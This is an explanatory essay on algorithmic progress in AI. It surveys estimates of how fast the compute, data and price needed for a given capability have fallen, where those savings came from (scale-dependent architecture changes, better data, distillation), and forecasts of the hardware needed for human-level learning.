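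GEPA, which researchers at Berkeley and other universities introduced in 2025, improves a model's written instructions, or prompt, and leaves its weights unchanged. A language model reads records of a few attempts and their feedback, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. GEPA keeps several versions of the prompt, each the best on some of the examples, so that one early success doesn't end the search. On tasks such as answering questions from several documents and following detailed instructions, GEPA scored higher than GRPO on average, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. The GRPO runs used 24,000 attempts and adjusted only a small set of extra weights.

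A better prompt can get a model to check its sources, but it can't contain the thousands of small adjustments that make someone good at mathematics. Similarly, in Lenton and colleagues' puzzles, written notes could help with familiar rules but not with new ones. GEPA is therefore most useful when each attempt is expensive and the model already has most of the skill. RL can keep improving a model beyond what the best prompt can achieve, if there is money for the attempts.

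| Method | Attempts saved, compared with GRPO | Compute | Student's size | Stronger teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | no separate figure | about a tenth of the GPU-hours of RL | 8 billion parameters | yes |
| Self-distillation (SDPO) | about 4-fold | one extra reading per attempt | 8 billion parameters | no |
| Prompt evolution (GEPA) | up to 35-fold | fewer attempts, plus the rewriting of prompts | 8 billion parameters | no |

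### Who pays for the teacher?

On-policy distillation has the clearest saving in money, about $32,000 in the Qwen comparison, but that figure leaves out the cost of training the teacher. If the teacher's own RL had cost $1 million, it would take about 31 such students to recover the expense. The teacher's training belongs in F in the cost formula, so the method saves money only when T is large. A company that has already built a large model to sell has paid F anyway, so it does save money by distilling smaller models from it.

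In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel suggests that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months because anyone can collect a public model's answers and train on them. If so, a follower's low spending is a poor guide to the original cost of developing the same abilities.

Yang and colleagues cite evidence that text written by a strong teacher model can be up to seven times as effective as real text, but that the student's progress soon levels off near the teacher's ability. Distillation can therefore pass on a skill efficiently, but the first model to acquire that skill has to learn it some other way. Self-distillation and GEPA could help that first model, since both can work without a stronger one. However, the comparisons with GRPO used models with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models.

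## How fast has progress cut the compute and data needed?

Distillation, synthetic text and self-distillation have each saved data or compute in particular experiments. Researchers estimate the combined effect of all such improvements by comparing new models with older ones that perform equally well. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which newer methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a developer needed 10^24 FLOP to reach some test score in 2022 and 10^23 in 2024, the gain is 10 over two years, or a factor of about 3.2 per year.

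Researchers quote the rate either as a yearly factor or as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed falls by half:

**yearly factor = 2^(12 / halving time in months)**

If the compute needed halves every 8 months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. Modest differences in halving time compound quickly. Over six years, halving every 16 months cuts compute by a factor of 23, halving every 8 months by 512, and halving every 4 months by about 262,000.

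### Two ways to measure it

The simpler method measures how quickly the training compute needed to reach a fixed score falls. The researcher picks a score, lists the models that reach it, and keeps each one that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. The slope of a line fitted to these models over time, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly rate.

This method requires few assumptions, but few models land near any one score, so two or three of them can determine the whole line. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's newsletter that, taken at face value, this would mean the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, each year.

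The other method fits one equation to models of all sizes and ages. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from the Chinchilla scaling law, in which a model's error L falls as its number of parameters N and training tokens D grow. They then let both become more effective over time:

**L = A/(N × e^(gt))^a + B/(D × e^(ht))^b**

Here t is the time in years, and g and h are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token count for more. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows at the rate g + h, and the halving time is 0.69/(g + h) years. (The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The equation omits the scaling law's unavoidable error E, which the data were too noisy to pin down.)

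Fitting an equation uses data from every model, not just the record-holders. But it requires assumptions, including that progress is smooth and that every laboratory is equally good in any given year.

### From image recognition to language models

Hernandez and Brown published the first well-known estimate in 2020. They retrained publicly available image classifiers to measure how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a program that had transformed image recognition in 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. They found a much faster fall in translation, where a 2017 model matched a 2014 one with 1/61 of the compute, a halving roughly every six months.

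Estimates depend on the method as well as the task. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used the same image test as Hernandez and Brown, but fitted a scaling law with a time term to about a hundred image classifiers, and estimated that the compute needed halved every nine months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predict text from Wikipedia and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). Writers usually round this to threefold, the figure that undermined Cotra's forecast.

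That interval is so wide that the total saving is almost unknown. If the compute needed halves every 14.3 months, it falls by a factor of about 190 over nine years. If it halves every 4.5 months, it falls by a factor of about 17 million. Ho and colleagues extrapolate a 22,000-fold saving from 2014 to 2023, but they warn that no comparison in their data shows a saving of even 10,000-fold. A later calculation with updated data gave an even wider interval, with savings of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

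Predicting text is only a proxy for what people want from a model, and most tests of useful skills last only a year or two before models score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. Models that never took the same test can then be compared through others that took both. The rate of progress follows in three steps:

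1. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, capability C rises with training compute F as C = k × ln F + b. The slope k measures how much extra compute helps. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models each, give an average k of 0.168.
2. With k fixed, every other model's compute and capability give its value of b, which measures the quality of its methods and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year.
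3. To match a year's rise in b with compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The estimate of k is the weak point because it rests on only twelve models. LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of about 4 a year, LLaMA 3.1 alone gives about 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. When the researchers tracked the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

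The highest of the prominent estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track how the least training compute needed to reach a given score on an index of widely used tests has fallen. It fits a separate trend line for each of a series of scores. The median line shows compute falling by a factor of 16 a year, and a subjectively weighted average gives about 60. One line gives 30,000. For the following year, the post forecasts a lower factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

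In February 2026 Anson Ho, one of the lead researchers on the 2024 study, reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

| Estimate | Period or evidence | Halving time | Yearly factor (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, retrained models (2020) | 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7 |
| Image recognition, fitted equation (2022) | about 100 models | 9 months | 2.5 |
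| Predicting text (2024) | 2012–2023 | 8.4 months | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) |
| Combined capability scale (2025) | 38 tests | 4.6 months | 6 (1–50) |
| Catch-up on an index of tests (2025) | 2023–2025 | 2 to 3 months | 16 to 60 |
| Anson Ho's best guess (2026) | review of earlier estimates | 3.6 months | 10 (2–50) |

### Why the estimates disagree

The later figures are higher partly because they measure something broader. The 2024 study covers only pretraining and the prediction of text. Test scores also reflect post-training, which includes RL and has improved a great deal. Progress may also have sped up, though Ho and colleagues found no strong sign of that in their data up to 2023.

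Test scores can also exaggerate progress if companies train on similar material, as apparently happened with the earlier ARC puzzles. Anson Ho thinks this justifies only slightly more scepticism about the fast estimates, because newer models also get better at things nobody tested.

Another difference is that "catch-up" in MIRI's title refers to how few resources a later developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. The later developer knows that the goal is possible and can often train on the earlier developer's output. As with distillation, the resources it uses don't indicate how much it would take to reach that level first.

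All of the estimates for recent models rely on incomplete data. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so researchers infer it, and they know least about the compute used for RL. If an estimate leaves out a new model's RL, the model seems to have used less compute than it did, and progress seems faster. On the other hand, a study that covers only pretraining leaves out improvements in RL.

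The economist Parker Whitfill raises a deeper problem with the fitted equations in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). Laboratories choose how much data to use, and their choice may depend on how good their methods are. Suppose one company has excellent methods and modest data, a rival has poorer methods and a huge dataset, and their models come out equally good. An analyst who assumes that both used the same methods will conclude that data hardly matters.

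That mistake feeds directly into the estimated rate. With only the data term, the equation becomes

**ln L = ln B − b × ln D − (b × h) × t**

The 2024 study's fit estimates b, the benefit of more data, and b × h, the yearly fall in error when data is held fixed. Dividing b × h by b gives h, the rate of progress, so underestimating b makes h too large. The fit's value for b is about 0.04, but experiments in which one team varies the data and keeps its methods the same give about 0.37. If b should be 0.37 and the fit's value for b × h is right, the true rate of progress is about a ninth of the study's estimate.

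The ninefold reduction applies to the exponential rate, not the yearly factor, so a halving time of 8 months would become 72 months, and a factor of 2.8 a year would become 1.12. Anson Ho calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 paper.

But Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first pass. It covers only the data term, and the two values of b could differ for other reasons, such as the size of the models in each dataset. The bias can also run the other way, since companies with the best methods may also have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true growth rate of 45% a year was estimated at 93% when better methods were paired with less data, and at 16.5% when they were paired with more.

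A simple comparison also counts against a correction as large as nine. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that this improvement equals a factor of 2 to 5 a year, based on how MMLU scores rise with compute in OpenAI's other models. One test and one pair of models aren't enough to establish the rate, and the newer model may have learned from a stronger one. Still, the comparison suggests that 1.12 is too low, and "several times a year" describes the evidence better than any single number.

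### The record in reinforcement learning

Studies of RL have mostly tracked experience instead of compute. Dorner (2021, *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*) collected learning curves from published papers and recorded how many frames or steps each algorithm needed to reach a fixed score. Dorner then fitted an exponential curve to the lowest number achieved by each publication date.

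| Task | Halving time of the experience needed | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | 10 to 18 months | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Simulated robots, given exact positions and speeds | 5 to 24 months | 1.4 to 5.3 |
| Simulated robots, seen through a camera | 4 to 9 months | 2.5 to 8 |

The Atari range depends on which agent's score is the target. The experience needed to match DQN's median score halved every 11 months, while the experience needed to match C51, a stronger agent from 2017, halved every 18 months. The camera results are the least reliable, since that set of tasks dated only from 2018. Their trend also can't continue for long, because on one walking task it would mean that an agent could learn from a single step within six and a half years.

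Almost all of the gains came from off-policy algorithms, which reuse old experience, so some of the savings in data required extra compute. The retuned versions of Rainbow, for instance, needed less than a tenth of the experience to reach the same median score, but one of them used 32 times as much compute per frame. On those figures, that version used up to three times as much compute in total. Dorner thinks most of the other improvements added far less compute than that, but didn't measure it.

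A measured gain in efficiency can also come from retuning an old algorithm rather than from a new idea. Researchers first tuned Rainbow for small amounts of data two years after it came out. Earlier papers had mostly aimed for high final scores, so their learning curves may understate how quickly the older algorithms could have learned. The curves also leave out training done during development. OpenAI's engineers kept changing the network of their Dota 2 agent during its original training. Once they had the final design, they could retrain the agent with less than a third as much practice.

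Meanwhile, the experience used in the largest Atari runs grew from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion about five years later, doubling every seven months. The best median score doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames, and about every 23 months with a limit of 200 million. Dorner infers that extra experience accounted for about half of the progress, and better algorithms and more compute for the rest.

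Later agents allow a rough check on the Atari trend. BBF appeared about eight years after DQN and matched its performance with between 1/140 and 1/500 of the experience. That means the experience needed halved every 11 to 14 months, which is within Dorner's range. MEME's median saving of 35-fold over Agent57 took only about two and a half years, a halving roughly every six months. This faster rate may be because Agent57 was the first solution to a hard problem, and first solutions usually use much more experience than necessary.

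Progress in games and simulated robotics may not be representative of progress elsewhere. Dorner chose these areas because many researchers work on them, which probably makes progress faster than in other areas. Dorner also found too few comparable results on physical robots to measure a trend.

For RL on language models, outsiders have measured individual improvements but not a reliable yearly rate, again because there is too little public data on compute. Epoch AI's review lists estimates that single post-training techniques improve performance as much as a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in pretraining compute would. For the first reasoning models, it gives an equivalent gain of about 10-fold on some science and mathematics tests. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3-fold a year for post-training without explaining it.

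### The cost of training and the price of use

Making a model of a given ability cheaper to train doesn't necessarily make it cheaper to use, or vice versa. The developer pays for training once, while customers pay for every question. For example, an over-trained small model costs more to train than a compute-optimal model of equal ability, but less to use.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of using AI to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

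The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year. Two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer a new ability can charge extra for it until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than technical improvement.

Using prices from April 2024 to October 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of the chips. After also removing the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that better algorithms cut the cost about 3-fold a year. This is close to the 2024 estimate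 for pretraining, but neither figure confirms the other because they measure different things.

Cheaper tokens may not lower a buyer's bill. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) analysed 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that prices for models of equal quality roughly halved each year in 2025 and 2026. The price per completed task stopped falling, however, because reasoning models write so much more text that the extra length cancelled out the lower price per token. The estimated rate of decline for equal quality also depends heavily on the tests used. When Zhu excluded tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated rate changed by about two-thirds.

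Roodman and Bye track the price paid by a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, whereas Zhu tracks prices across the market. That probably explains much of the difference between a 13-fold fall in price and a halving.

The dollar cost of training a model to a fixed level depends on how much compute it needs and the price of that compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar's worth of AI chips delivers about 1.49 times as much computing each year as the year before. If the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the cost falls about 15-fold, and Ho's interval of 2 to 50 becomes roughly 3 to 75. Meanwhile, the leading companies have increased the compute in their largest training runs 5-fold a year and their spending on each run 3.5-fold a year, so training the best new model costs more each year even though matching the previous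 year's best keeps getting cheaper.

The price of using a model also affects the cost of RL. Erdil and colleagues priced one attempt at $7.50. At the rate of price decline Roodman and Bye measured, that attempt would cost 58 cents a year later with a model of the same ability. A company training its newest and largest model would save much less, because that model has to write its own attempts.

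## Did those savings come from better algorithms, better data or larger scale?

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gives as his best guess that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two networks don't look very different. Much of the saving may have come from better training data, or from a few changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

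The source of the savings matters because savings that appear only in very large training runs do little to help anyone hoping to reach human level with small ones.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the source of the 22,000-fold saving that the 2024 study estimated. They trained a small transformer (3.6 million parameters), the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Then they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well.

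| Modern component | Compute saved by using it |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's signals before each layer instead of after | 1.87-fold |
| An update rule that adapts to each weight (AdamW) | 1.67-fold |
| A newer way of marking word positions | 1.44-fold |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17-fold |
| A newer schedule for the size of weight updates | under 1.05-fold |

When the researchers simultaneously undid the four kinds of change made since 2017 (everything in the table except AdamW), the compute needed rose only 1.33-fold. If the savings were independent, they would multiply, and the compute needed would have risen 3.55-fold.

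They found a similar shortfall comparing the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for text before transformers appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted advantage of 21.7-fold for the transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

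The researchers suspect that the parts of a design suit one another. An old part may work worse in a modern design than it did in its original one, so swapping only that part exaggerates how much it has improved. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, though, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training runs give 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

Either way, these changes are far too small to explain a 22,000-fold saving. Including other papers' estimates for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts networks (which use only some of their parameters for each token) brings the total saving to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

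### An advantage that grows

The next experiment tested whether the transformer's advantage depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted the same kind of curve to each design:

**L − 1.9 = A / C^α**

L is again the prediction error, 1.9 is its unavoidable part, and C is training compute. A larger α means extra compute reduces the error faster. Its value was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a transformer with 2017-style components and 0.093 for the modern transformer.

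The two transformers improve at almost the same rate, so the modern components save roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale. The LSTM improves more slowly. If a developer gives the 2017-style transformer ten times as much compute, the LSTM needs about 21 times as much (10^(0.089/0.067)) to achieve the same improvement. The transformer's advantage therefore roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The paper puts it at about 77-fold at 2017's typical level of compute. At 2023's level, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, it is about 1,300-fold, without any change to either design.

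That figure assumes developers divided their compute well between network size and data. Many probably didn't before 2022. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised using most extra compute for larger networks, but in 2022 the Chinchilla paper showed that data should grow as fast as network size. Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that following the 2020 advice wasted little compute at 10^20 FLOP, but multiplied the compute needed by 3.7 at the 2023 level and would multiply it by more than 30 at 10^25 FLOP.

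The total saving by 2023 is then

**352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360**

The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 352, with compute still divided in the old way. Dividing it better adds 3.7. Everything else adds 2.6, including an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts networks. Because the factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and the two scale-dependent improvements make up 88% of the total:

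**ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88**

That still leaves a factor of 6.5 to reach 22,000. Better data could make up the difference, but Fogelson, a co-author of the paper, has said that they don't claim it must.

The estimated saving varies a lot with the size of the training run. The middle row below comes from a follow-up essay, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026).

| Training compute | Estimated saving, 2012–2023 | Average yearly factor |
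|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | about 20-fold | 1.3 |
| 10^18 FLOP | about 155-fold | 1.6 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | about 3,360-fold | 2.1 |

### The choice of reference

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline, because some gains change with scale. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year and changes only the size of the run. Its compute-equivalent gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

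Both calculations are correct, but only the comparison with ordinary transformers is useful to someone who already uses transformers. A forecaster who projected the 63% forward would be predicting savings over a design that companies have abandoned.

Earlier studies mostly assumed that this problem did not arise. Ho and colleagues, who combined 38 tests into one measure of capability, had too little data to check whether better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, so they assumed that they do. It is less clear how much this assumption distorted the 2024 estimate. That study included many models of different sizes and dates, so its equation could in principle separate the effect of time from that of compute, but the two rose together, which makes this hard to do.

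### Five orders of magnitude

The main weakness of Gundlach and colleagues' result is how far it extrapolates. Anson Ho points out that their LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the level at which the paper draws its conclusions. The 3,360-fold figure compares 2023's transformers with LSTMs whose performance at that scale was extrapolated from these smaller runs.

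Small errors in the slope become very large over that distance. When the researchers varied the difference between the two values of α by 25% either way, while keeping the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930. The researchers also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might improve faster with scale. Engineers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and few have done the same for LSTMs.

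The conclusion that scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is more reliable than the estimate of the total, since it held under these variations. It could even understate their share. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts networks also grows with compute, although their estimates of its size conflict. One estimates a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP.

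### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has argued that most progress credited to algorithms is progress in data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often machine-written text, much of it aimed at the skills that tests measure. Millidge cites Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Companies also pay data suppliers billions of dollars a year, which fits this view.

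Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data to see which mattered more, and expected the data to. Patel and Han ran a version of that experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which was made by using a trained filter to select useful pages from a far larger crawl. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets with up to 10^19 FLOP and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions.

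Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The 2025 recipe with the 2025 data was only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 pair, compared with the 44 times expected from multiplying the two gains. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, well below the threefold rate in the 2024 study.

Patel and Han give several reasons not to apply the 12-to-3.7 split to frontier models. Small networks can store less of their training text, so they gain more from careful selection. A large network may do better with more text of lower average quality, because heavy filtering leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a study which found that, with enough compute, training on unfiltered data works best.

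Many design improvements also make it possible to use more compute, by keeping huge training runs stable or fitting them into the memory of the available chips, but this experiment can't measure that benefit. Patel and Han also tuned few settings, used noisy tests, and didn't study machine-written text. Most of their datasets are selections from the same crawl of the web, and developers can select from a fixed stock only a limited number of times.

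Two differences between the studies help reconcile this result with Gundlach and colleagues'. Patel and Han's comparison begins in 2019, after transformers had replaced LSTMs, so it leaves out the largest source of savings that Gundlach and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues also kept the dataset fixed and measured errors in predicting its text, which by design excludes gains from better data. Patel and Han measured how well models answered questions, which training on well-chosen educational pages can improve a great deal.

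Some of the savings that seem to come from better data actually come from using data more efficiently. The engineer Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model on a test of common sense with fewer than 30 billion tokens, while the original probably trained on about 100 billion. But OpenAI had probably gone over the same text about ten times, and didn't yet know how best to balance network size and data. Allowing for this, Gundlach guesses that better text alone gave a 2- to 4-fold saving.

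Another part of the savings comes from distilling larger models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own compute would show a saving of more than thirtyfold.

### Where a 600-fold fall in cost came from

An open project by Karpathy, nanochat, allows a rough check in dollars. In 2019 training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Seven years later nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about a 600th of the price. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests one way to divide up that fall:

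| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software that makes fuller use of the chips | 2.5 |

Better data and algorithms together reduce the number of operations 40-fold, and the other 15-fold saving comes from making each operation cheaper. Byrnes chose the four numbers to be plausible and to multiply to 600, so they show only that this account could be right.

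Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the better use of data that followed Chinchilla, have produced a gain of less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. Software that suits a model to its chips can save a lot at first, but the savings are limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip. Byrnes gives no figure for the techniques that let models handle long inputs, or for RL and step-by-step reasoning, which give models new abilities more than they make old ones cheaper.

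Byrnes also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity in use drops from 60% to 40%, because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. If its engineers then restore it to 60%, they might call that a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider who has already counted the new chips should not count it again. Byrnes suspects that such accounting explains some of the higher figures from inside companies, including a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

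Byrnes says he wrote the essay quickly and is not an expert, and readers disputed parts of it. One listed many techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including an optimiser called Muon that is said to give about a 2-fold gain by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these techniques fall outside the period the paper covers, which ends in mid-2023. Another reader thought RL should count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a larger one trained without it.

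### Do small training runs get cheaper too?

If most of the saving depended on larger training runs, it is a poor guide to how much a developer on a small budget could save. A developer who had stayed at 10^16 FLOP would have seen about a 20-fold gain from better methods by 2023. Gundlach and colleagues note that this is less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware over ten years.

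However, the transformer's full advantage should apply to a learner with as much compute as a person, because the central estimate for a human lifetime, 10^24 FLOP, is nearly 80 times the 2023 level in the table above. But to use that much compute well, a transformer needs about 2 to 4 trillion tokens, depending on the Chinchilla fit. That is 10,000 to 20,000 times the 200 million words that Patel estimates a person takes in by adulthood.

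The better balance introduced in 2022 saved compute partly by using more data. By Gundlach and colleagues' formulas, models trained with it at the scale of 2023 needed 3.7 times less compute but about four times as much text to reach the same performance. One of the two largest savings in compute therefore moved models further from human sample efficiency.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how scale dependence could block a cheap path altogether. In an extreme version of their model,

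**capability = min(A, T) × T**

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until somebody pays for a bigger run.

But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their employers were scaling up. A company that expects ten times as much compute next year has little reason to look for methods that excel with little compute. Economists call this effect of incentives on research directed technical change. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for those methods and find them. On this view, the record reflects what developers wanted, and a cheaper path remains possible because the limits of small-scale learning are largely unexplored.

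A public contest gives this argument some support. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, programmers compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible, without changing the data. Starting from a GPT-2-style recipe, they had cut the compute needed about 30-fold by early 2026, and nearly all of the time they saved came from doing fewer operations. Gundlach spreads this gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives 1.6-fold a year, but the contestants put the improvements together in about two years.

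The gains were slightly larger for the small model than for a medium-sized one. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the tricks probably won't work on larger models. That makes them less useful to frontier companies, but is to be expected when people deliberately optimise for small runs. The contest also suggests that the removal experiments missed something. For 2019 to 2023, Gundlach's team would have predicted a 2.85-fold gain at this scale, while the contest's trend implies a 6.77-fold gain.

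A thirtyfold gain is still far less than 22,000-fold, and the contestants were only reaching an old target with less compute. Finding more efficient methods for frontier abilities may itself take a lot of compute. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says many ideas look good in small tests but not in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. Studies of algorithmic progress generally count only the compute used in the final run.

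Nearly all of this evidence comes from pretraining. Forethought knows of no study that measures how the savings from better RL methods change with scale. It expects them to grow, because small models produce fewer successes for RL to reinforce and tend to stop improving at a lower level of performance. If it is right, a small developer could copy the best RL recipe exactly and still gain much less from it than a company with a large pretrained model.

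## How much cheaper could human-level learning become, and who expects it?

Byrnes estimates that better core algorithms have reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold since 2018, but expects a far larger reduction from a method nobody has found yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that about one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) from random parameters and run it at human speed. This AGI would keep learning as it worked and plan with a world model, like a brain, and it would not start by imitating human text.

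### Fitting a mind on a gaming chip

The estimate starts from how much computing a brain does. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes adapts Carlsmith's method:

**10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 FLOP per signal = 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second**

Carlsmith allowed for up to ten times as many synapses and up to 100 operations per signal. Byrnes prefers the low end because some research suggests that a nerve cell combines its inputs with little more than simple logic. The top of the range is close to 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second, the peak speed of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card.

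Byrnes thinks even this figure is too high, because engineers would need to reproduce only the brain's algorithm, not its cells. Byrnes compares this to copying the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that copied it almost perfectly had trouble running at full speed on a 3,000-megahertz computer, while rougher copies ran the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines. Byrnes would cut the brain figure by perhaps another hundredfold, but offers no calculation for this.

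The AI also has to fit in the chip's memory. Byrnes guesses that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds roughly the same knowledge as a 2022 language model, and that this would compress to 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader mentioned people such as Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for 10 gigabytes but not for 100. Byrnes still kept the original forecast of a 75% chance that a gaming computer of early 2023 could run human-level AGI once engineers had spent a few years refining it.

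If the learner also matches the brain in training, bringing it to an adult level takes 20 years at human speed on one RTX 4090, or about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Byrnes expects developers to spread the work over many chips and finish in a couple of weeks, which would take about 520 of these cards, or about five with the extra hundredfold saving.

The main reason to think such an algorithm exists is that people have one. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and with this same design, which evolved for life on the savannah, people have learned to farm and build rockets. Children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language invented one, Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes takes this as evidence that brains don't depend on imitation the way language models do.

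However, we can't infer from the brain's efficiency how cheaply a chip could learn. A graphics chip reaches its top speed only on large, regular blocks of arithmetic, whereas most of the brain's synapses are inactive at any moment. Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI, argued that training would take about 1,000 of these chips because of their limited memory. The median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was that running a human-level AI would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 3,000 times Byrnes's upper figure, even though the forecasts were for a less demanding level of ability than his. Byrnes thinks an error of a factor of a thousand would most likely arise because researchers miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with more computation.

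### Paying for data with compute

In his essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), Samuel Knoche accepts that learners could need far less data but expects most of the saving in data to require extra compute. For example, imagined practice, replay and synthetic documents all add computation for each piece of real experience.

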